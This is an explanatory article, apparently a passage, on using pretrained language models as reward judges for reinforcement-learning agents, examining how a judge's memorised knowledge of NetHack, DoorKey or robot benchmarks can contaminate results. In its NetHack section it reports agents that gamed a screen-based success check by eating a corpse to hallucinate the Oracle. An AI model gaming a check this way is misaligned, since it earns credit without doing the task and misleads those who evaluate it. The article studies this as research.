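# Prior knowledge in pretrained language models that reward or judge agents

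## How can a pretrained language model reward an agent, and when does its knowledge contaminate the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a set of maths questions, and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually shifts it towards the actions that earned more reward. Traditionally the reward came from the game's own score, a formula an engineer wrote, or people's ratings of what the agent did. More recently, researchers have also shown the agent's behaviour to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text, and converted the model's answer into the reward. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of work that combines reinforcement learning with large language models, credits the first such study to Kwon, Xie and colleagues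 (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*.

A language model's training text may include guides to the game the agent is learning, the game's source code, or the answers to the test on which researchers will score the agent. This prior knowledge is useful, but it makes results hard to interpret. If the agent does well, the model may be good at judging behaviour in general, or it may have memorized information about this particular game. Testing in a game that nobody has written about would help separate these explanations, because they predict different scores there.

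### An agent, a key and a locked door

In the grid game DoorKey (Farama Foundation, *Door Key*), the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The state is the whole situation at one moment: the agent's position and direction, the key's location, and whether the door is locked. The agent chooses among numbered actions (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, toggle), and its policy gives each action a probability in each state. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

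DoorKey rewards an agent only for reaching the square. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives after 40 receives 0.64. An untrained agent acting at random will almost never find the key, then the door, then the square, so nearly every attempt receives 0 and the agent learns nothing from it. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

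A language model can help an agent learn faster by supplying extra rewards for progress toward a goal, such as picking up a key. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this in a grid world with a key, a door and a goal. The reward they derived from a model's comparisons singled out the moments when the agent picked up the key and opened the door. Their agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by a similar agent whose only reward was +1 at the goal.

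The model could do this because of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Text in which keys open doors is common, and a model that predicts such text well has picked up the connection. A pretrained model that gives feedback on an agent is a judge, and each piece of feedback ("state 2 is better", "this answer is correct") is a label. The judge's prior knowledge is whatever it brings from training and does not read in its prompt. For example, DoorKey's mission text tells the player to use the key on the door and then get to the goal, so a judge that reads this text in its prompt does not need to know the plan from training.

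The agent may itself be a language model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to this case. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. If there is an answer key, a simple check can supply that reward. Otherwise people use a judge, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes their hope that the judge's knowledge will pass to the model in training.

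### Four ways to get a reward out of a judge

The judge can compare descriptions of two states and pick the one that shows more progress towards the goal, or declare a tie. Researchers train a reward model, a separate network that turns any state into a number, on many of these labels. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses another way to turn comparisons into numbers. Its judge compares the current position in Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game, with a set of reference positions whose final scores are already known. A position that wins 70% of its comparisons receives the final score found 70% of the way up the sorted reference list.

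The judge can also give a score directly. Kwon and colleagues used a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether the behaviour meets the objective. A script turned "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0. In a bargaining game, agents trained on these labels were on average only 4% less accurate at following the desired negotiating style than agents trained on the true reward.

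The judge can also write the reward as a program, without ever looking at the agent. For DoorKey, the code might add 0.3 once the agent holds the key and 0.5 once the door is open. Eureka, a well-known example, has a model write several candidate programs and keeps the one that trains the best agent. The model needs facts about the environment because its code has to refer to the right variables. When Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write reward code for simulated robot-arm tasks, performance was 5% without background information on how the environment works and 76% with it. The smaller Llama 3 70B went from 0% to 10%. Whatever GPT-4o had already learned about the simulator was therefore far from enough on its own.

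The remaining method asks no question. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text or a picture, arranged so that things with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had a language model suggest a goal such as chopping a tree, embedded both the goal and a caption of what the agent had just done, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two:

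similarity = (caption · goal) / (length of caption × length of goal)

The lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, and lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The agent receives the similarity as its reward if it is above a set threshold, and otherwise receives nothing.

Similarity scores take little compute but are rather crude. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes a version that represents a sentence by its words and ignores their order. An agent trained to collect gold without killing monsters ended up behaving almost identically to one trained to kill monsters without collecting gold. Prior knowledge also affects these rewards, even though the model isn't prompted for a judgment. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that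 accuracy with images depends heavily on how closely the agent's view resembles the images in the model's training data. Schoepp and colleagues mention a case where simply making the simulator look more realistic improved the reward.

Klissarov and colleagues tested all four methods on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Only preferences gave a usable reward in all of these environments. Direct scores did nearly as well as preferences on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack. Reward code depended on having suitable variables to read, and embeddings performed worst.

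### From preferences to numbers

A preference label contains no quantity. To get one, most researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every state has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring state A to state B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

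Suppose the agent holds the key beside the locked door in state A and wanders without the key in state B, and the half-trained reward model scores these states 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.818. The training penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the judge's choice. The judge picks A, so the penalty is −ln 0.818 = 0.20. If the judge had picked B, the penalty would have been −ln 0.182 = 1.70.

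The slope of that penalty determines how far the scores move. For the expected label A, it is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If the two scores are treated as free numbers, one full step raises r(A) to 2.18 and lowers r(B) to 0.32, which lifts P to 0.87. For the surprising label B, the scores would move by 0.82 in the other direction, to 1.18 and 1.32, ranking B above A. Real training takes far smaller steps and averages over thousands of labels, but a confident mistake by the judge still has a strong effect. A tie moves the two scores closer together. If the judge picks A in 80% of many comparisons, the gap settles at ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39.

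This arithmetic is the same whatever led the judge to choose A. The judge may have used the mission text in its prompt, the common knowledge that keys open doors, or a DoorKey tutorial from its training data. The label is the same in each case, so the reward model and the agent are too. Since nobody can identify the source of a reward from its values, the argument depends on what the judge could have learned beforehand.

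### General, environment and benchmark knowledge

General knowledge, such as the fact that keys open doors, holds across many environments, and people rely on it constantly. In the experiments of *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), players could tell from one glance at a simple platform game that they should fetch the key, open the door and avoid the spikes. When the experimenters redrew the objects as plain coloured blocks but kept the rules the same, players took more than twice as long to finish and died more often.

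Environment knowledge concerns one specific game, simulator or code repository. In DoorKey, the agent opens a door with action number 5, "toggle", and the game stores the door's state as 0 when open, 1 when closed and 2 when locked. A judge couldn't work out these codes from common sense, but one that had learned the documentation could recognize a locked door in a grid of numbers.

Benchmark knowledge is knowledge of a test's answers, reference solutions or scoring rule. For a set of maths questions, it would include the answer sheet. The formula 1 − 0.9 × (steps / limit) is a scoring rule that gives higher scores for fewer steps. A judge that has memorised it could favour quick routes over careful exploration, even though the prompt contained nothing about speed.

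General knowledge and environment knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Du and colleagues tested their method in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where their agents typically learned to attack cows and to place crafting tables. Someone who has never played Minecraft might think of attacking a cow, but the crafting table is a Minecraft convention, and whether it counts as general or environment knowledge depends on how many games share it.

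### When knowledge becomes contamination

Contamination ordinarily refers to test items. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines it as the appearance of benchmark examples in training data, including paraphrases, translations and discussions of them. Removing exact copies leaves the reworded questions in the data. Contamination occurs when developers scrape a benchmark's files, when the training data includes blog posts that explain the solutions, or when instruction data imitates the questions. Developers sometimes also add benchmark examples deliberately to raise their leaderboard scores.

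For judges, it is better to define contamination relative to the claim being made. Prior knowledge contaminates a result when it makes the result look like evidence for something the result does not support. The definition above leaves out material such as a game walkthrough, which is not a test item but can fully explain why a judge gave good labels. It also includes some remembered material that does not undermine the conclusion being drawn.

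Suppose a team trains a DoorKey agent with a judge that has seen the game's source code, and the agent reaches the green square in 95 of 100 fresh levels. The team can still claim that the agent plays DoorKey well, because the game itself records whether the agent reached the square. Benchmark knowledge could undermine that claim. If the 100 levels were instead a published set, and the judge's labels drew on remembered solutions to them, the score would overstate how well the agent does on other levels.

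If the team claims that the method will work in an environment the judge has never encountered, the same 95 is weak evidence, because the judge had already encountered this one. Environment knowledge may account for most of that result, and the judge won't have it in a new environment. General knowledge would probably still apply if the new environment follows ordinary rules, but it would mislead the judge in a game where keys lock doors permanently.

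Whether a judge's prior knowledge contaminates the evidence depends on the claim being tested. A paper might reasonably set out to show that its method saves engineers from writing rewards for well-documented software, in which case the judge's knowledge of that software is part of what is being tested. The same score can still be contaminated evidence for another claim in the paper's abstract.

### Purpose or rival explanation?

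Many of the people who build these systems want the prior knowledge. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), for example, designed *Motif* to give agents the common sense that people have recorded on the internet. A judge with no prior knowledge would be an untrained network whose labels were noise, so on this view prior knowledge is not in itself a flaw. The approach can also work in practice. In Crafter, Du and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching goals suggested by a language model. These agents unlocked about six achievements per episode without ever seeing the game's list of achievements, compared with fewer than three for agents that only sought novelty and nine for an agent given the true reward.

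Gaps in a language model's knowledge limit the rewards it can provide. The language model in the Crafter experiments never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such a gap can permanently keep the agent from learning a key skill. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a similar concern about reward code, which relies on common sense from pretraining and may be inadequate for specialised tasks that the training data never covered.

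Kwon and colleagues found early evidence that a model may label rewards partly from memory. They gave GPT-3 four well-known games from game theory, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, without naming them, and asked which outcomes met an objective such as the largest total payoff. Stating the objective in the prompt raised labelling accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points over a prompt without one. When they shuffled which payoffs went with which pair of moves, the gain fell to 36 points, even though the question was no harder in principle, since finding the largest total only takes addition. They suspected that the familiar versions had been in the training data. That is a guess about the cause, and three quarters of the gain remained after the shuffle, so memory explains at most part of it.

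Klissarov and colleagues tested a language model as a judge of Wordle, in which colours tell the player which guessed letters are right. The judge's preferences tracked the value of a position almost perfectly. When the researchers changed the colour code, creating a variant they called Eldrow, the preferences correlated with value very poorly. Hints in the prompt about the new rules brought the correlation back. The result can support both the view that a judge's success in a familiar game is no evidence of success in an altered one, and the view that such failures can be repaired. Here the repair took only a few lines of text because the rules were simple enough to write down.

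The two views conflict less than they seem to, since hardly anyone denies that models draw on their training data when they judge. The dispute is about what success in a famous game shows. The sceptics have the stronger argument there, because anyone who claims that a method works in unfamiliar environments has to test it in one. Even a fair comparison of rewards can mislead. Pan and colleagues note that the learning algorithm, the choice of data and the way of sampling answers can all produce gains that seem to come from a better reward.

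A language model can know a game and still judge it badly, which sceptics can overlook. Freeciv, which is modelled on Civilization, is fairly well known. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of Freeciv positions in which the side with the higher visible score goes on to finish worse, and asked five frontier models which position would turn out better. The models were right 26% to 34% of the time, where chance is 50%, and warning them that scores can mislead barely helped. Four of five frontier models also fell below chance on pairs of this type in chess, which people have written about for centuries. A small judge that Liu and colleagues trained on the replayed outcomes of Freeciv positions reached 77.5%, and its skill carried over to a ruleset it had not seen. When they trained the same small judge on a frontier model's preferences instead, it stayed below chance.

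## What did the NetHack experiments show about the judge's knowledge of the game?

Much of the early evidence that a language model's knowledge can be used to train an agent comes from NetHack, a 1987 computer game. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and tries to bring back an amulet from the lowest level. Players have been writing guides to NetHack for decades, so a model trained on internet text has probably seen a great deal about it. *Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023) used such a model as its judge. The results show that the judge's labels can train a good agent, but it is much harder to tell whether the judge needed to remember NetHack or only to understand English.

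### From game messages to a reward

Between 10 and 20% of NetHack's screens include a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Motif's judge receives only these messages, not the map, the agent's health or the action that led to the message.

To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues first trained ten agents on the game's own score for a billion steps each, and saved 100 games at every 100 million steps. This produced about ten million observations, from which they drew 500,000 pairs. Their judge was Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. They prompted the judge to describe its knowledge of NetHack and the game's goal, then analyse the two messages, and finally pick the better one or neither. If a script couldn't find a choice in the answer, it prompted the judge once more, and the researchers dropped the pair if that failed too.

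In one published example, the judge compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." Its response first stated that players descend through the dungeon to reach the Amulet of Yendor, then chose the staircase because it might lead deeper. The prompt doesn't mention the Amulet, so that detail came from the judge's prior knowledge of NetHack. But the judge misread the message, which describes a staircase leading up. The choice was still sensible, since a staircase and a helmet look more promising than solid stone to almost anyone, and the detail about the Amulet may have contributed nothing to it.

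The reward model is a small network that reads a message letter by letter and learns from the labels by the Bradley–Terry method. The researchers rescaled its scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then converted them into the agent's reward:

reward = r / N³ if r is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the rescaled score of the message, and N is how many times the message has appeared in the current game. Suppose "You find a hidden door." has a score of 1.6. The agent receives 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.2, the agent can never receive more than about 1.9 from this message in one game. It gets more reward by looking for high-scoring messages that it hasn't seen yet. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" count as different messages, so the agent also gets more reward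 for killing different kinds of monsters than for killing the same kind repeatedly.

The median cut-off removes noise but also discards information. Several of the lowest-ranked messages describe the player kicking a pet, and the agent receives 0 for these, just as it does for a dull message.

In the last step, a new agent learns to play from scratch. It sees the screen and its own statistics, and it learns from the judge's reward alone or from a weighted sum of that reward and the game's. The judge isn't used during this step because it produced all its labels beforehand.

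### Higher scores and a hallucinated Oracle

On the main task, getting a high game score, agents trained only on the judge's reward beat agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both did better still. The score-trained agents tended to rush down the dungeon, where new levels bring points but the monsters are more dangerous. Agents trained on the judge's reward fought more, gained more experience and lived longer. They also killed their pet, which earns points, in 33.4% of games, compared with 99.4% for the score-trained agents.

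Some tasks gave a reward only when the agent reached a certain level of the dungeon. Agents that learned from the game's reward alone never reached the third or fourth level in these tasks, while those with the judge's reward made progress. But on the easiest version, which required reaching only the second level, a simple curiosity bonus for unfamiliar observations eventually produced a higher success rate than Motif.

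These results are out of date as measures of how well AI can play NetHack, but the comparisons within Motif are still useful because they held most of the set-up fixed and changed one part at a time. When Klissarov and colleagues let a language model choose the moves itself in 2023, it made no progress. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 playing the game directly, with a control program and written rules that it can improve between attempts. In an early run it prayed at a bad moment and died with a score of 576. In a later run it waited until its own program allowed a prayer, recovered, and reached 25,822.

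The hardest of the original tasks was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing otherwise, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. The original paper reports that agents that combined this reward with the judge's succeeded about 30% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 40% in its retelling.

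The researchers watched the successful agents and found that they almost never left the first level. An agent would survive for thousands of steps until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse. Eating the corpse causes hallucinations, which make the game display monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking, and if it lived long enough, the monster sometimes appeared as the Oracle. The software checked for success using only what appeared on the screen, so it gave the agent the reward.

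The trick seems unlikely to have come from the judge's memory of NetHack guides, which describe hallucination, because the judge compared isolated messages and its prompt never mentioned the Oracle. D'Oro, one of the two lead researchers, discusses the result in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, where a commenter attributes the trick to reinforcement learning and says the language model only supplied a reward that made the agent more capable in general. Dharna and colleagues report a similar speculation, that the judge's reward let the agent explore far enough to come across rare game mechanics. The labels may also have helped in a more specific way. Two of the most highly rewarded messages ask whether the player wants to eat a corpse, so the reward could have made agents more willing to eat whatever they killed, though nobody has tested this.

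Klissarov and colleagues also changed the success condition so that a hallucinating agent no longer counted. Agents trained on both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often.

A small change in the prompt had a much larger effect on behaviour. The reworded version called the two texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", invited comments on uncertainty and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. Agents trained on the resulting labels went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the score task. It neither added nor removed any fact about NetHack, so if deleting the game's name from the prompt changed an agent's behaviour, the change in wording alone might be the cause. An experiment that deleted the name would need to compare the result with several rewordings that keep the name and the other facts about the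 game.

### How much did the judge know?

Before settling on Llama 2, the researchers asked two models what they knew about NetHack. Llama 2 70B gave a full answer, including the game's 1987 release, its descent from Rogue, the Amulet and the permanent death of characters. FLAN-T5 XXL, an earlier model from Google, wrongly called NetHack a first-person shooter. The researchers took Llama 2's answer as a sign that it knew enough to serve as the judge. If a model doesn't know a game, they suggested training it further before using it as the judge.

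This check shows that Llama 2 knew about NetHack, but not that its labels depended on that knowledge. The paper doesn't report training an agent on labels from FLAN-T5, which would have been an obvious next step. If those labels had worked equally well, knowledge of NetHack would have seemed unnecessary. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because FLAN-T5 is a weaker model in general and might be bad at comparing sentences.

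The comparison of model sizes has the same weakness. Klissarov and colleagues got labels from versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Agents trained with larger judges reached the third level more often, and the largest judge was much more consistent on the Oracle task. Larger models usually remember more facts about NetHack, but they are also better at following instructions and working out what a sentence implies. The researchers expected gains from "domain or common-sense knowledge" and didn't try to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

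A later rerun makes the size result look less general. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, which introduced a system called ONI, reran Motif's published code with two newer judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. It found no significant difference between the two on the score task or the Oracle task. The newer small model may know as much about NetHack as the old large one did. Or the older small models may have been poor at understanding text, while the newer one understands it well enough that extra knowledge of the game adds nothing. Neither study measured what each size of model knew about NetHack, so both explanations remain open.

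Most of the messages that the reward model ranked highest require no knowledge of NetHack, since they report that a door has opened, a monster has died or the player has gone down the stairs. A possible exception is "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol." It sounds like a threat, but in NetHack it indicates that the level has a vault with gold in it, so a judge that had learned from a guide would have a reason to rank it highly. But "It's a wall." is also on the list, so a high rank is weak evidence of such knowledge, and the researchers noticed that the judge tended to favour longer messages regardless of content. Near the bottom of the ranking is "You swap places with your kitten.", a harmless everyday event that an experienced player would hardly count among the worst in the game. Overall, the rankings seem to reflect good English, some feeling for dungeon games and perhaps a little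 knowledge of NetHack.

### A "zero-knowledge" prompt that names the game

The experiment with a "zero-knowledge" prompt seems to address memory most directly. Motif's normal prompt includes a sentence of advice telling the judge to favour a high score, with killing monsters, collecting gold and taking the stairs down as examples. All three earn points, so the sentence gives the judge a rough version of the scoring rule. The zero-knowledge prompt omits this sentence. Agents trained only on the resulting labels still performed well on the score task, although the advice improved performance significantly.

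"Zero knowledge" in the prompt's name refers to what the user contributes, and Klissarov and colleagues explain that the judge must rely entirely on its own knowledge of NetHack. The full prompt, printed in the appendix, includes instructions to describe that knowledge, state the goal of the game, and then use the knowledge to analyse the messages. A separate standing instruction, placed before every question, also describes the model as a judge of good play and progress in NetHack.

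The experiment therefore tests the value of hints. If anything, removing the hint makes memory more important, because the goal of the game now has to come from the judge. The good result is equally consistent with memory of a NetHack guide and with no more than the knowledge that players of dungeon games like to kill monsters and find treasure.

The researchers tested prompts with and without the hint, and both included the game's name. Running the same two prompts without the name would help to separate these possibilities. If the name mattered only when the hint was missing, the judge's memory would probably be supplying the goal and little else. If it mattered in both cases, memory would also be helping the judge interpret individual messages.

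Other versions of the advice show that one sentence in the prompt could strongly steer the labels and override whatever the judge knew about good play in NetHack. Compared with the zero-knowledge prompt, advice to favour gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, and advice to favour combat led to 150% more kills. Advice to go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. Under the combat prompt, the reward even encouraged attacks on the agent's own pet, which the normal prompt ranked among the least desirable events.

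### Exploration from counting

Another doubt is that the division by N³ could be responsible for much of the exploration that seems to come from the judge, since it rewards the agent for variety and requires no knowledge.

Klissarov and colleagues tested this by removing the judge and giving every message a value of 1, so that the agent was rewarded for seeing many different messages, good or bad. This reward alone was not enough to make the agents competitive with Motif on the score task, the fourth-level task or the Oracle task.

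The researchers also kept the judge but removed the counts, and this failed on the score task too. The judge favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack. But the agents were trained in a version of the game with no action for using such objects, and they got stuck in endless loops pursuing them. This is a small example of knowledge about the normal game misleading an agent in a reduced one. As long as there was some division by counts, the results changed little over a wide range of settings for the count term and the cut-off.

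So Motif needs both the counts and some way of telling good messages from bad. The ONI paper includes a comparison that bears on whether this has to be a language model. It tested the crude word-based similarity reward described earlier, which adds up word vectors (embeddings of single words) learned from general text. The goal was Motif's sentence of advice, and the similarity was divided by N³. This method has no judge that could recall a guide, yet it matched or came close to Motif on the standard tasks. Without the counts, it failed on all three tasks tested.

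Word vectors contain some prior knowledge, such as that "kill" and "combat" are related, but hardly anything about how NetHack works. Their success shows that agents can reach results like Motif's without environment knowledge in the judge, provided that a person supplies the advice and the reward includes the counts. It doesn't show that Llama 2 made no use of such knowledge. It also doesn't explain the zero-knowledge result, because the word-vector method needs the sentence of advice to compare the messages with.

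Motif's 500,000 pairs came from agents that had trained on the game's score, so even its results on the Oracle and staircase tasks depended indirectly on that score. ONI removes this source of help by querying its judge during training, using messages that its own agent encounters. The version of ONI that sorts messages into helpful and unhelpful matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did fairly well.

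However, ONI is no better than Motif as a test of what the judge remembers about NetHack. Its prompts also ask the judge to describe its knowledge of the game. The prompt for sorting single messages includes four worked examples. One explains that the sound of someone counting money means gold is nearby, so the judge doesn't have to remember this.

Both systems also needed few labels. Motif's performance fell only slightly when the researchers cut its data to about 100,000 pairs. ONI's judge typically labelled at most 0.04% of what the agent saw, and discarding 99% of those labels made little difference to the version with a trained reward model. ONI's developers point out that their tasks cover only the earliest part of the game, where a small fraction of all possible messages occur. A modest number of rough judgments seems to be enough for that part of the game.

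*MaestroMotif* (2024), a follow-up to Motif that trains separate skills and combines them, found that messages alone gave too little context for rewards tailored to each skill. Detailed knowledge of NetHack might be more valuable there than it was for Motif, but we can't tell from the early results how much more.

### Good labels from a model that predicts badly

In their 2024 study of several environments, Klissarov and colleagues tested another kind of knowledge, that of what happens next. In one test, a language model saw the current observation, an action and two possible next observations, one real and one random, and had to pick the real one. In the other, it had to identify which of two actions had led from one observation to the next. The model did rather poorly on both tests, where guessing would be right half the time. When asked to predict the next observation without being given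 options, it was correct 65% of the time on web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

Preferences from a language model nevertheless gave useful rewards in NetHack. The judge can apparently tell that finding a hidden passage is good without being able to predict the next screen. This is evidence against the idea that the judge simulates the game in detail. It is much weaker evidence on whether the judge remembers advice from a guide, since a person who had read every NetHack guide could not predict the exact contents of a randomly generated dungeon either. The NetHack prompt again named the game and asked the judge to recall it.

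The same study found that the judge could encourage variety without the explicit counts. The researchers showed it two sequences of observations instead of two single ones, and told it to avoid highly repetitive sequences. The resulting agents performed about as well as those with the count term. But performance collapsed if the judge's labels were collected before training rather than throughout it, or if the reward depended on only the current observation and not the recent past.

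Klissarov and colleagues also found that the judge's existing knowledge wasn't enough for one task from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. In this task, the arm has to sweep an object into a hole. The judge was PaliGemma, a small model that takes images and text as input, and agents trained on its feedback succeeded only 15% of the time. The researchers then trained PaliGemma to reproduce captions that GPT-4o had written for images from the task. Training on about 100 captioned images improved results significantly, and PaliGemma lost little of its ability on general tests of image understanding.

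They attributed the initial failure to a gap in the judge's prior knowledge. As further evidence, they reported its perplexity on the captions, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It was 16, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely pieces of text at each step. But predicting the captions also required PaliGemma to work out from a picture where the arm and the object were, and practice at captioning would improve that skill even if the model already understood the task perfectly. The fix also brought in knowledge from GPT-4o, which wrote the captions. The experiment supports the practical claim that a little data from the environment can make a weak judge useful, but it is only loose evidence that the judge lacked prior knowledge.

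Perplexity is a rather weak warning sign. The altered Wordle rules described earlier ruined the judge's preferences, but perplexity rose only modestly, from 5.06 on a description of the normal rules to 6.97 on a description of the new ones.

### The missing experiment

No published replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run Motif with the name NetHack removed from the judge's prompt. Klissarov and colleagues have made Motif's code and training curves public, so such a test would mainly need new labels and computing time to train new agents. Deleting the name might not be enough, because messages about newts and grid bugs could still reveal the game to the judge.

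The closest recent experiment, in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), uses a language model to help work out how an environment behaves rather than to judge an agent in it. Performance fell when the researchers replaced meaningful names with uninformative labels, but the model still mentioned MiniGrid, the family of games that includes DoorKey, in 48 of 50 runs.

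## Does prior knowledge also shape reward code and goals written by a language model?

A judge that writes its reward as a program can use its memory more directly than Motif's judge could. Simulators and games often come with published code that includes an expert's reward for each task, and a model trained on that code might reproduce that reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known system of this kind in *EUREKA*. They anticipated this objection and argued that their test tasks were too new for the judge to have learned much about them.

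### How Eureka writes a reward

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that computes what the agent observes, which a script extracts. This code includes variable names, such as those for the positions of a robot's fingertips, but not the expert's reward. The rest of the prompt contains general tips on writing reward code and nothing specific to the task.

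GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate rewards. Eureka trains an agent on each one, measures the agents with the benchmark's own score, and keeps the best candidate. It sends this candidate back to GPT-4 with a report on how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. Each run has five rounds and each task gets five runs, for a total of up to 400 candidates per task.

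In one example, a simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first reward depended only on how close the object was to the target, and the agent scored 9.29. GPT-4 then added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, and the score rose to 10.43. But the formula was wrong, because above a speed of 5 the penalty shrank as the object spun faster. The code subtracted exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and almost nothing at 6. Eureka selects candidate rewards by how well the trained agent does, so it can keep one with a faulty formula.

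Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym, and 20 came from Bi-DexHands, in which a pair of robot hands does things like opening a bottle or passing an object. They report that Eureka's rewards beat the experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because they also report that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 others, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%. Eureka had the advantage that it could check hundreds of attempts against the score that would decide the result, though the training settings favoured the experts' rewards.

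### What the cut-off date rules out

The GPT-4 version in these experiments had a knowledge cut-off of September 2021. Ma and colleagues argue that both benchmarks came out at that time or later, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned much about them from the internet.

This argument works well for Bi-DexHands, which appeared in 2022, because a model can't copy reward code that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. The argument is weaker for Isaac Gym, because its paper came out in August 2021, just before the cut-off. In both cases, the argument assumes that the stated cut-off is accurate and that no later data entered the model's training.

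The date doesn't rule out knowledge of older, similar tasks. Isaac Gym's tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and making a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid run. Versions of these had been standard reinforcement learning exercises for years, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have known them even if it had never seen the Isaac Gym code. Rewards for running robots usually combine forward speed, a bonus for not falling and a penalty for effort. GPT-4's published attempts at the humanoid task moved towards this combination. One version rewarded speed and upright posture, and the next added a penalty for effort. GPT-4 may have learned the combination from older reward code or worked it out from the training reports. It could also have recognised the task, because the code in the prompt defined a class called "Humanoid".

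Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on the older humanoid task from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection from 2016, to check that it could handle differently written code. The agent trained on Eureka's reward scored 7.68 for forward speed, compared with 5.92 for the agent trained on the official reward. This shows that the method works with another simulator, but the task was released before the language model's training cut-off, so the model may have seen its code during training.

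### Did GPT-4 copy the experts?

Several of Eureka's results are hard to explain if GPT-4 was copying the experts' reward code. Its first-round rewards were worse than the experts' on average and overtook them only after revision, whereas copied code should have matched them from the start. In a task where two hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, the expert's reward led to success only 11% of the time. Starting from that reward, GPT-4 raised success to 91% in a single round of revision.

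The researchers also calculated the correlation between Eureka's rewards and the experts' during training on the Isaac Gym tasks. Most correlations were weak and a few were negative. On the cabinet-opening task, one of Eureka's rewards had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's but trained a far better agent.

The correlations were lower on tasks that were more complex and less common in the research literature. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts do worse on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different and better reward. But a model relying on memory would show the same pattern, because it would stay closest to published rewards on the tasks with the most published rewards. The famous tasks also tend to be simple, and a simple task such as keeping a pole upright has few sensible rewards, so these correlations can't show which explanation is right.

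The researchers tested Eureka by training a simulated hand to spin a pen, which no one had managed before. The reward problem was fairly familiar, though, because GPT-4 wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, which is an existing Isaac Gym task with a pen in place of a cube. The researchers then reused that reward with a sequence of target orientations that made up a spin.

It therefore seems unlikely that GPT-4 succeeded by copying the benchmarks' rewards. It probably did use general knowledge of how people reward robots, but how much this helped is unknown. The paper's ablations removed the rounds of revision, removed the detailed training report and replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, but they kept the meaningful variable names. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the experts on most Isaac Gym tasks. Because GPT-3.5 is weaker in general, this comparison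 has the same flaw as Motif's comparison of model sizes.

### The same benchmarks with newer models

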